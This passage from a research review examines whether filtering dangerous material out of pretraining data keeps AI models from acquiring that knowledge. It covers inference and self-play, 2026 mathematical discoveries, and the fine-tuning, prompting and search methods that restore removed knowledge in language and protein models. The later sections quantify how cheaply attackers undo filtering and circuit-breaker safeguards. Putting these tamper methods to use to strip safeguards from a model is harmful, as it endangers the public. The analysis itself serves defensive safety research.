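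Finally, many users couldn't guide a model through rebuilding the removed knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about baking can't tell a good explanation from a plausible bad one, and may not know what to ask when the butter melts. But they can describe the result they want without knowing the method's name, and a stronger model will ask its own questions and plan its own work. This argument is therefore most convincing for a novice with a weak model, and less so if the user knows more or the model is more capable.

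### Does scale help the filter or the model?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, as measured by the compute slowdown. But stronger models infer more from what they have, which should make filtering less effective. Both can be true because the slowdown compares a filtered model with unfiltered ones, while the inference tests measure what a single model can do.

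Suppose a small model trained on everything correctly answers 10% of questions about croissants, and a model of the same size trained without the croissant material answers 8%. Two much larger models trained the same way score 70% and 30%. Filtering lowers the score by 40 points at the larger size and only 2 at the smaller, but the larger filtered model still answers nearly four times as many questions as the smaller one. For a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, the 30% matters more than the gap.

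The studies also tested very different models. The slowdown figures come from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, which predicted text immediately and have little ability to reason. The models that combined two or three facts were among the best available in 2025.

Size by itself may not improve inference. When Sobotka and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same training data, the larger ones memorised the invented facts faster but generalised less from them to closely related facts. The researchers suggest that a large model can store each fact separately, so it relies less on learning the pattern behind them. More pretraining before the invented facts appeared, however, made inference stronger. Companies have increased both size and training, so we can't predict from this result how their models will behave. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and it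 couldn't reason in writing during the test.

A large filtered model might also improve without inferring the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford warn that it may learn from the few documents that a filter misses. An ordinary test would not distinguish this from working out the answer.

### An experiment that could settle it

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know exactly what each model was trained on. They could do this by inventing a subject, as Sobotka and colleagues did. The subject could be a family of imaginary musical instruments, with rules relating their materials, sound and care. Some conclusions would follow from two scattered facts and others from five. The researchers would then train models from scratch on four versions of the data.

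| Version of the training data | What a rising score would show as models get stronger |
|---|---|
| Facts and conclusions | How well models learn conclusions that the text states |
| Facts only | Models are inferring more |
| Conclusions in a few missed documents, without the facts | Models are learning more from the filter's mistakes |
| Neither facts nor conclusions | Models are exploiting clues in the test itself |

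The researchers should vary model size and the amount of training separately, since these had opposite effects in the earlier study. They should ask each model the questions twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once allowing long written reasoning. Small models can't make much use of written reasoning, so this experiment would need models with more than 7 billion parameters, the same range in which Rathi and Radford want to see filtering studied.

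If larger models trained on the facts alone stayed near chance while those that also saw the conclusions improved, filtering would be getting more effective. If the models trained on the facts alone improved too, a filter that was good enough for one generation of models might not be good enough for the next. The answer could also depend on whether people have the model reason in writing before it answers. Judging by the invented couples, immediate answers might stay poor at sizes where written reasoning already recovers most of what the filter removed.

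## Whether a system can surpass humans without the removed material

Inference recovers only what the remaining documents imply. But a system that surpasses people has to produce something better than anything in its training data. A model that can do that may also rediscover material that a developer removed, or discover dangerous knowledge that nobody has written down yet.

Researchers have built systems that surpass humans. Some play against themselves, some average out the mistakes of many people, and some try many answers to problems whose solutions a program can check. Self-play needs no human examples, while averaging can't produce an answer that nobody gave.

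### Learning a game from its rules

AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, was the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go. Its early versions first learned from thousands of games between people. According to DeepMind (2017), its successor AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion.

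Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They gave their program, AlphaZero, the rules of each game but no human games or advice.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't explored much. This search produces better move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z, the training program adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce:

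(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those the search found. The third, weighted by a constant c, discourages extreme parameter values. A better network makes the next search better, so the program keeps improving by training on its own games.

The researchers then had AlphaZero play a 100-game match against a strong program in each game.

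| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Training time needed to overtake a leading program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | Under 2 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | 60 | – | 40 | 8 hours (for an earlier AlphaGo) |

The training times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games in parallel.

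The chess results also include a clean test of deletion. Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 openings people play most often, each recorded more than 100,000 times in an online database. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but it discovered all 12 and played each frequently during training.

This was possible because the rules of chess fully specify which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can play millions of games and learn from the results without human help. A developer would have to delete the rules to meet the strict standard for chess openings. Nobody has a comparable rulebook for a living cell, so a program can't learn biology by playing against itself.

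### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also surpass the people it imitates if they make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models to predict the next move in online chess games. The models learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The first two both reached a rating of about 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95% against the weaker player, so the first model was much better than anyone in its training data.

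The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much a model favours its most probable output. If the model assigns probability p to a move, at temperature τ it plays that move with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ). Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 15% make each of four blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions and plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it plays the best move 64% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time.

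Low temperature therefore works like a vote. The best move wins if it has more support than any other single move, even if most players got the position wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that an adjustment like this is necessary in their simplified setting, where every player counts equally in every position. A model that copies the players' average behaviour gets their average score, which can't exceed the best player's.

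The gain came from fairly few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature to almost zero raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that they blunder in different places.

The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from. The researchers suspect that stronger players vary less, so a vote has fewer individual errors to cancel. They found that moves in common positions did vary less as the rating limit rose. A vote can also make play worse. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a low temperature will make the model fall into it nearly every time.

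Suppose a filter removes every professional book on baking croissants but misses hundreds of amateur posts, each wrong about something different. A model could learn the majority answer on each point and give better advice than any of the posts. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can surpass all its sources when each is reliable on a different part of the subject. A developer therefore can't assume that a missed document is harmless just because it contains mistakes.

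But voting can't select an option that nobody proposed. If no amateur thought of chilling the dough, averaging their advice won't produce that step. Zhang and colleagues likewise say their result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers of reasoning models often use problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions, and each gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Since nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy, it might learn to do things that weren't in its training data.

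Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods mostly don't have this effect. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

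For example, suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. Given 256 attempts at either problem, it has a 92% chance of solving it. Training might raise its chance per attempt to 60% on the first problem and lower it to zero on the second. Its average score would rise from 1% to 30%, but it could no longer solve the second problem.

The base models could have reached the right answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind their rarest successes. In one set of 25 very hard problems that a base model had solved, it gave valid reasoning at least once for 24. The pattern also held for programming, where guessing is unlikely to pass all the tests. The researchers also found that the base models gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training selected from solutions the base models could already produce.

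Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve. The trained model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts tested.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. The sequence could plausibly matter. Suppose a problem requires two unusual steps, and a base model takes each once in 1,000 attempts. It would take both about once in a million attempts, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from. But if it first trained on problems that need only one of the steps, until it took each 90% of the time, it would solve the combined problem 81% of the time.

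Yue and colleagues suggest that more training or repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. The models they studied answered in one go, without tools or a chance to experiment. The dispute is also partly about what counts as new. They acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so a correct answer is meaningful only if the model can produce it in a realistic number of attempts. They used up to 1,024 attempts for some problems.

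How long a data filter's effect lasts may depend on which side of this dispute is right. If Yue and colleagues are right, a base model that almost never produces a harmful answer should stay that way through reinforcement learning. If a curriculum can build new abilities out of simpler ones, the developer would also have to monitor the tasks the model is trained on. In either case, testing a filtered model with one attempt per question is not enough, because an attacker who can check answers would need only one success in 1,000 attempts.

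### Mathematics that no document contained

In 2026, AI systems produced many mathematical results that were not in any earlier document. In March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had worked on for several weeks (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials, and that several other mathematicians then confirmed the counterexample. On 6 October, OpenAI released 712 papers at once, according to *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

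One clear example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the goal is to determine whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. Faster methods exist, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some constant c greater than zero.

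Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, roughly the length of 100 long books. The method also counts how many solutions a puzzle has. Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, has checked the result.

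An internal OpenAI model independently proved a similar result at about the same time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler versions of the proof within days. Two companies' models making the same discovery in the same month suggests that it wasn't a fluke, and that keeping a discovery out of one company's training data might not keep it secret for long.

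The models could not have reached this result by repeating or averaging what experts had written, because most experts believed the opposite. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from two years earlier on two similar conjectures, which AI has also since refuted. One was about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was about finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. The notes describe both conjectures as widely believed, partly because many people had looked for faster methods and failed.

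That kind of text may have held models back. In August, an unreleased Claude model improved a longstanding bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The model at first expressed doubt about its result and continued only after some encouragement. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned from its training data that open problems are hard and that AI models have limits.

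These discoveries still drew on a great deal of human mathematics. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works. Some are about 3-SAT, but others cover octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, or tensors, which are tables of numbers with several dimensions. This range suggests how hard it would be to prevent a discovery by removing the work it builds on. Before October, someone who wanted to keep a model from finding a fast method for 3-SAT would have had little reason to delete papers on octonions. However, researchers helped write the paper, so the citations don't show which works the model needed.

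OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, relied more visibly on earlier work. Its model proved that a three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the mathematics breaks down, in finite time. The model used an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. If their papers had been missing from the training data, the model would have had to invent the approach as well as apply it. It may have been able to do so, but the proof isn't evidence that it could.

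The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that a model trained on the surrounding field can go beyond its documents, but much weaker evidence about a model trained on nothing from that field.

### Models that stop at 1930

A more direct way to test removal is to train a model only on old text and see how much of what people found out later it can work out. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

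They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on recent web pages. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic, but worse on tests of knowledge. When the researchers dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. They suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models learned from raw scanned text only 30% as efficiently as from versions transcribed by hand, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

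The most relevant test for filtering is programming, since talkie's training data predates digital computers. The researchers gave vintage models of several sizes a few example Python programs, then 100 attempts at each new problem. These models did far worse than modern ones, and all their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. The best answer reversed a simple cipher. The prompt showed a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

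That one change shows some understanding of how to undo an operation, which talkie could have learned from old arithmetic books. Everything else came from the examples in the prompt, so the result does not resemble reinventing programming. The vintage models improve at this test as they get larger, but slowly.

Levine and colleagues also used the probability talkie gave to each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events to measure how surprising the text was to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Filtered subjects may follow a similar pattern, in that removed material should be easier for a model to predict when it closely resembles what remains.

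Even a filter based on dates lets some later text through. A library may give a modern book the wrong date, or an old book may have a modern introduction. The researchers built a classifier to find documents that mention things from after the cutoff date, but information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War still got into talkie. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name several of Franklin Roosevelt's laws from the 1930s. If 0.01% of talkie's training data came from later documents, that would be 26 million tokens, or about ten times the amount of French text in GPT-2's training data.

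Later training can also bring in modern influences. The researchers used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to train talkie to hold a conversation, but they also used Claude to judge its answers. After this stage, the smaller version had begun answering in numbered lists, a modern style.

Such leaks matter for an ambitious test suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues hope to test models on discoveries and inventions made after their training text ends, but they report no results. If a model did produce general relativity, they would have to show that its training data contained no misdated text describing the theory.

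General relativity would also be a fairly favourable case. By 1911, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved space that Einstein used. Astronomers had measured a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain, so a model could have checked its theory against that measurement. A discovery that needs a new experiment would be much harder to make from old text.

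So far, these models are too weak for the test to be conclusive. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. The models that made the discoveries of 2026 are far stronger than that. If talkie's successors fail, it might be because the removed knowledge is impossible to rebuild, or only because rebuilding it requires a more capable model.

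### Training only on science and mathematics

Developers could also train a model on science while leaving out material about people. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal called STEM AI, in which a developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses tools that examine its internal workings to make sure it reasons only about those problems. A model trained on little information about people should be worse at deceiving or manipulating them, but it might still design new materials or help to cure diseases.

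Hubinger raised several objections. Even a model that considers only scientific problems might build another system that considers other things too, if that helped solve those problems. The original model would also have much narrower uses than a general assistant. It couldn't help with AI safety research, because that requires thinking about people and what they want. In the worst case, it would produce powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no easier to control.

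Separating scientific text from text about people would also be difficult. Medicine is about people, reports of experiments describe what people did, and many statistics papers use human examples. Self-play shows that a system can become superhuman without any information about people, but it shows this only for games with complete rules. The mathematical results of 2026 came from general language models, so they don't show that a model trained on science alone would do as well.

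STEM AI is also almost the opposite of the filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested. It would remove novels, news and conversation, but keep the chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon. It addresses the risk that a model will act against people, rather than the risk that people will misuse it. A developer worried about both would also have to remove most of biology and chemistry, leaving little more than mathematics, physics and engineering.

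### Why the same ability finds harmful things

If a filtered model can surpass people in a field, it can probably also find harmful things in that field that they missed. The reasoning needed to find a faster method for 3-SAT could also be used to find a weakness in a cipher. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos to find mathematical flaws in HAWK, a digital signature method, and in a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Neither flaw affects today's computer systems in practice. A filter could not have removed descriptions of these flaws from the training data, because nobody had written any.

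The prompts, which Willison (2026) reproduces in part, also show that the model needed to be pushed. One includes the complaint that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and don't try without a lot of prompting. Such reluctance offers little protection, because persistence was enough to overcome it.

Cost might offer more protection, at least against the largest efforts. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow took about 10,000 agents running for 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, according to The Next Web. That is about a century of work for one agent. But the 3-SAT method took only 14 million tokens of output, which would cost $350 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens. This leaves out the cost of training the model and of its failed attempts at any other problems, but someone using a finished model wouldn't have to pay for the training.

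The need for feedback is a more lasting constraint. Most of these systems improved by making many attempts and learning quickly which ones worked. A game has a winner, a proof checker accepts or rejects each step, and a program passes its tests or doesn't. If a discovery takes 10,000 attempts, 100 computers that each check one attempt every 10 seconds can check them all in about 17 minutes. A laboratory that can run 20 three-day experiments at once would need more than four years.

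As with rebuilding removed knowledge, slow feedback helps a filter work most in biology and least in computing, where a model can test its own ideas. A developer can't easily take away the model's ability to run these tests, because much of the useful work in computing depends on it.

Slow experiments also hold back legitimate biologists. Publishing an experiment saves later readers from repeating it. If a filter removes the paper, a model helping to design a vaccine must work without the result or ask someone to run the experiment again. In laboratory work, a filter is therefore more likely to keep the model from recovering the removed knowledge, and also more likely to keep it from surpassing human researchers. Accurate simulations of cells or automated laboratories would weaken both effects.

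## How removed knowledge is put back after training

Someone can give a filtered model the missing knowledge by fine-tuning it on the removed subject or by putting a relevant document in the prompt. Fine-tuning adds the knowledge permanently, while a document helps only as long as it stays in the prompt. Filtering makes the fine-tuning slower, but it does very little to stop the model from using a document it is given.

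### Fine-tuning a filtered language model

O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter with fine-tuning in mind. They trained their filtered models further on specialist biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Each step adjusts the model's parameters once, after a batch of text. Ten earlier studies tried similar attacks on models with at least a billion parameters, and none went beyond 3,000 steps.

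The extra training raised every model's WMDP score, but the filtered models still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one. Models that relied on circuit breaking, the post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, returned to the unfiltered model's score after only a small amount of training. The researchers conclude that filtering resists more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards they tested.

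Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' scores unchanged, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. Many people fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes, and some of them could remove a post-training safeguard by accident.

In one test, however, filtering did worse than a strengthened form of circuit breaking. The researchers disturbed the models' internal processing, without changing any parameters, while the models answered multiple-choice questions. This attack was surprisingly effective on the filtered models, but it failed when the researchers presented each answer option separately. They therefore suspect that it improved the models' guessing rather than their knowledge of biology.

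In their plain-language account, O'Brien and colleagues call the result tamper resistance rather than tamper robustness, because they expect that enough good text would eventually restore the knowledge. The University of Oxford's less cautious announcement quotes Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead authors, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The models' scores rose during fine-tuning, so the results don't support such a strong claim. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the missing information explains these models' slow recovery, and argue that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery.

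### Why a resistant model can still be cheap to restore

In October 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The paper is mainly about biological models, but it also estimates that using this kind of attack to reverse the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' language models would cost less than $100 in computing. One full fine-tuning run takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50 at $5 an hour. That run didn't fully restore the filtered models to the unfiltered level, but $100 would pay for one twice as long.

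The attack undid the filtering with about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining used. Building and running the full two-stage filter took roughly 15 times as much computing as the attack.

Undoing the alternatives to filtering costs almost nothing, so filtering can be more than ten times as resistant to retraining and still be cheap to undo. If 10,000 training steps cost $50, each step costs half a cent.

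| Fine-tuning needed to undo a safeguard | Cost of computing |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | $0.50 |
| 500 steps | $2.50 |
| 10,000 steps | $50 |
| 100,000 steps | $500 |

A safeguard that withstands 10,000 training steps is 100 times as resistant as one that withstands 100, but breaking it costs the attacker less than $50 more. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

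The researchers think the bigger obstacle could be finding text that contains the missing knowledge. The quality of this text matters as well as its quantity, since the models recovered less from the same number of tokens of less carefully selected text.

The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues infer that a good collection of training text might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable help from experts. Hazardous text could be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. If the text cost $20,000 and the computing $50, making the model ten times more resistant would raise the total cost of the attack from $20,050 to only $20,500. An attacker with a limited budget would therefore worry much more about the text than about the computing.

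The $20,000 is only an illustration. The WMDP figure includes writing and checking thousands of test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need to do. O'Brien and colleagues also say nobody knows how the effort put into such a collection relates to how well it works. The estimate of less than $100 leaves out the cost of the collection because it assumes the attacker already has suitable text.

An attacker also needs people who can judge the text, run the training and check the result. Some groups may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model, according to the October study. A lack of skill will probably stop fewer groups as AI agents do more of the work.

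Only one attacker needs the text and expertise to restore removed knowledge to an open-weight model. If a well-funded group does this and publishes the restored model, everyone else can download it. Scarce text and expertise therefore protect best against people working alone, and only until someone else shares a restored model.

How much harm an attacker can do by restoring the removed knowledge depends on the model. Fine-tuning that only reverses the filter brings a model back to the level of its unfiltered version. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, the unfiltered version answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Restoring a much stronger model would help an attacker much more.

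### How much text a model needs to recover

Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. They fine-tuned their models on medical papers and measured how much text each one needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied the unlearning method that Li and colleagues had introduced with WMDP to an unfiltered model. With 1.8 billion parameters, undoing each kind of filtering took the following amounts of text, relative to undoing the unlearning:

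| Method | Text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 3 times as much |
| Token filtering with replacement | 13 times as much |

The unlearned model was by far the worst at predicting medical text before fine-tuning, but it improved almost as soon as fine-tuning started. A very low score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a safeguard will last.

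In *DETER*, undoing document filtering in a model with a billion parameters took only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, which is less than the length of a long book. Undoing token filtering took about 230,000. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models hadn't fully recovered after training on 3,000 times as much text as the document-filtered model needed.

The models differ in size and training, but the choice of test probably explains much of this difference. Predicting the next word in a medical paper depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts. A model can pick up vocabulary and style very quickly, so it may catch up on this test while still being far from having learned medicine. Most WMDP questions require specific knowledge, which the model may not learn until it reads a document that contains it. The small models also had less to catch up on, because even the unfiltered one knew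 little medicine.

*DETER*'s main experiment tested a way to make recovery harder. During pretraining, the researchers regularly interrupted normal training with a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to recover, 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. For their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the increase was only threefold.

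This is a large improvement, but 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model. On medical questions, the model also lost its advantage over a token-filtered model by the end of the longest attack.

### Supplying the missing text in a prompt

To test what a filtered model can do when given a document, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

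This is expected, because the filter left the models' reading comprehension intact. Their scores remained slightly lower, possibly because a model does best when it can combine the passage with knowledge from training.

The test was easy because each prompt included a passage that contained the answer and nothing misleading. A real project would require a person to combine many documents that contradict each other or leave things out, and a model with gaps in its background knowledge might misunderstand some of them. The result is strong evidence that a filtered model can pass on information from a supplied document, but weaker evidence that it can make good use of a whole specialist literature.

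Adding circuit breaking often made the filtered models fail to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. The two methods therefore seem to complement each other, since filtering lasts longer under fine-tuning and circuit breaking works against information supplied in the prompt.

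An attacker with the model's parameters can get around both filtering and circuit breaking. None of the defences held when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts. Fine-tuning can remove the circuit breaking without teaching the model much biology, because the supplied text contains the biology. The attacker may therefore need much less training text than for an attack on the filter alone, which weakens the argument that filtered models are protected because such text is scarce.

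### Why agents that search weaken the guarantee

In these tests, the researchers chose which document to supply. An AI agent can find documents itself by running a search, reading the results and searching again for whatever is missing. A filter can keep knowledge out of the model's parameters, but the user has access to a whole system, including the search tool and everything it can reach.

Much of that material is probably what the developer removed. Pretraining text comes largely from public web pages and papers, which stay online after they are deleted from a training dataset. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, having a model read a 10,000-token paper costs five cents, and the user doesn't need to know how to train a model.

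Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated the most that a skilled attacker could get out of it. It let the model browse the web for this assessment because browsing had substantially raised scores on biology risk tests in the company's earlier work (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). After further training, gpt-oss did better on many biology tests but still scored below OpenAI's o3 model on most of them.

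The researchers also looked for signs that limiting biology data had helped. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. It had not halved those datasets for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. After the researchers removed both models' tendency to refuse, the two scored about the same on biology.

Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it. Roland and colleagues likewise found that a filter achieved little when it left half the material in place. Wallace and colleagues also take some reassurance from the result, because if halving the data took little away, an attacker may not gain much by quickly training gpt-oss on more biology.

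O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that search tools add limited risk because a person could use them without the model. In autumn 2026, O'Brien called this a mistake that came from thinking of AI systems as chatbots. O'Brien already knows how to program, but still gets a lot of help from AI agents that run experiments day and night. An agent could likewise help a would-be attacker who can find the right papers but lacks the time or skill to read hundreds of them, work out which ones apply and solve the problems that come up.

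O'Brien now says that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune a model or put the removed information in its prompt. O'Brien wants developers to find methods that stop a model from learning a dangerous subject, or from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Filtering can still make an agent less useful. An agent that knows little about a subject may choose poor search terms or trust an unreliable source, and it will have to read more before it can help. If it runs on a company's servers, the extra reading gives the company more chances to intervene. These advantages of filtering may shrink as agents get better at research, which is one reason Jerry Wei of Anthropic gave for not relying on it.

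### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Filtering is the main safeguard developers use for models that learn from biological sequences. Many of these models are open-weight, and they are easier to retrain than leading language models because they are much smaller. The October 2026 study tested how well filtering works on models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models.

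A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. During pretraining, the model learns to predict letters that have been hidden in these strings. To do this well, it has to learn which combinations of amino acids tend to occur in working proteins.

The researchers started with about 50 million protein sequences and made four filtered versions of the data. Each broader filter also removed everything the narrower ones did.

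| What the filter removed | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|
| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect any animal, plant or other eukaryote | 0.26% |
| Proteins from all viruses | 0.88% |
| Proteins from all viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.8% |

They then trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, giving each the same amount of training. At most sizes, they trained one model on the full data and one on each filtered version. At 3 billion parameters, they trained models only on the full data and on the versions produced by the two widest filters.

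The database records which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could remove nearly everything they meant to. A text filter can only estimate what each document is about, so this experiment comes closer to testing a perfect filter than the language-model studies do.

The researchers tested the models on three tasks. The first was predicting hidden amino acids. The second was predicting how mutations affect a protein, which they scored by comparing the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the third, they used the model's internal signals to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

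Filtering made the larger models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins. The table shows how the effect grew with model size and how much it cost to fine-tune a filtered model until it predicted viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The costs for the smaller models are calculated from the computing the study reports, at its price of $4 per chip-hour.

| Parameters | Rise in prediction loss on viral proteins, widest filter | Change in mutation score on viral proteins, all-virus filter | Cost of computing to recover from the widest filter |
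|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | 0.00 | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | 0.00 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | −0.02 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | −0.07 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | −0.12 | $47 to $79 |

Filtering changed the prediction loss on other proteins by less than 0.01 at every size. In the folding task, the largest model with the all-virus filter did 2.8 percentage points worse on viral proteins and 0.6 points better on others.

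As with language models, the gap grew because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the mutation score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for those with the all-virus filter. Both groups of models improved by about the same amount on other proteins.

The wider filters had a larger effect, but not in proportion to how much they removed. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect. The effect was also very uneven. In the largest model with the all-virus filter, a single family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the rise in loss. The unfiltered model performed best on that family, so performance there had the most room to fall. An average over all viral proteins can therefore make a filter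 look more effective than it is for most of them.

### What it took to restore the protein models

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences brought the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered models at every size. For the largest model, restoring its predictions of viral proteins took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. Restoring its mutation score cost about $16 to $24. The fine-tuning slightly harmed predictions of other proteins, but at 650 million parameters the harm was at most about a tenth of the gap it closed. In later training, a restored model behaved almost exactly like one that had never been filtered.

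Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored some of the missing ability. After training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model made up 63% of its original shortfall on viral mutations and 33% on another set of viral tests. The unfiltered model gained more from the same data and stayed ahead. Some of what a model learns from non-viral proteins evidently also applies to viral ones, and a virus filter leaves those non-viral proteins in the training data.

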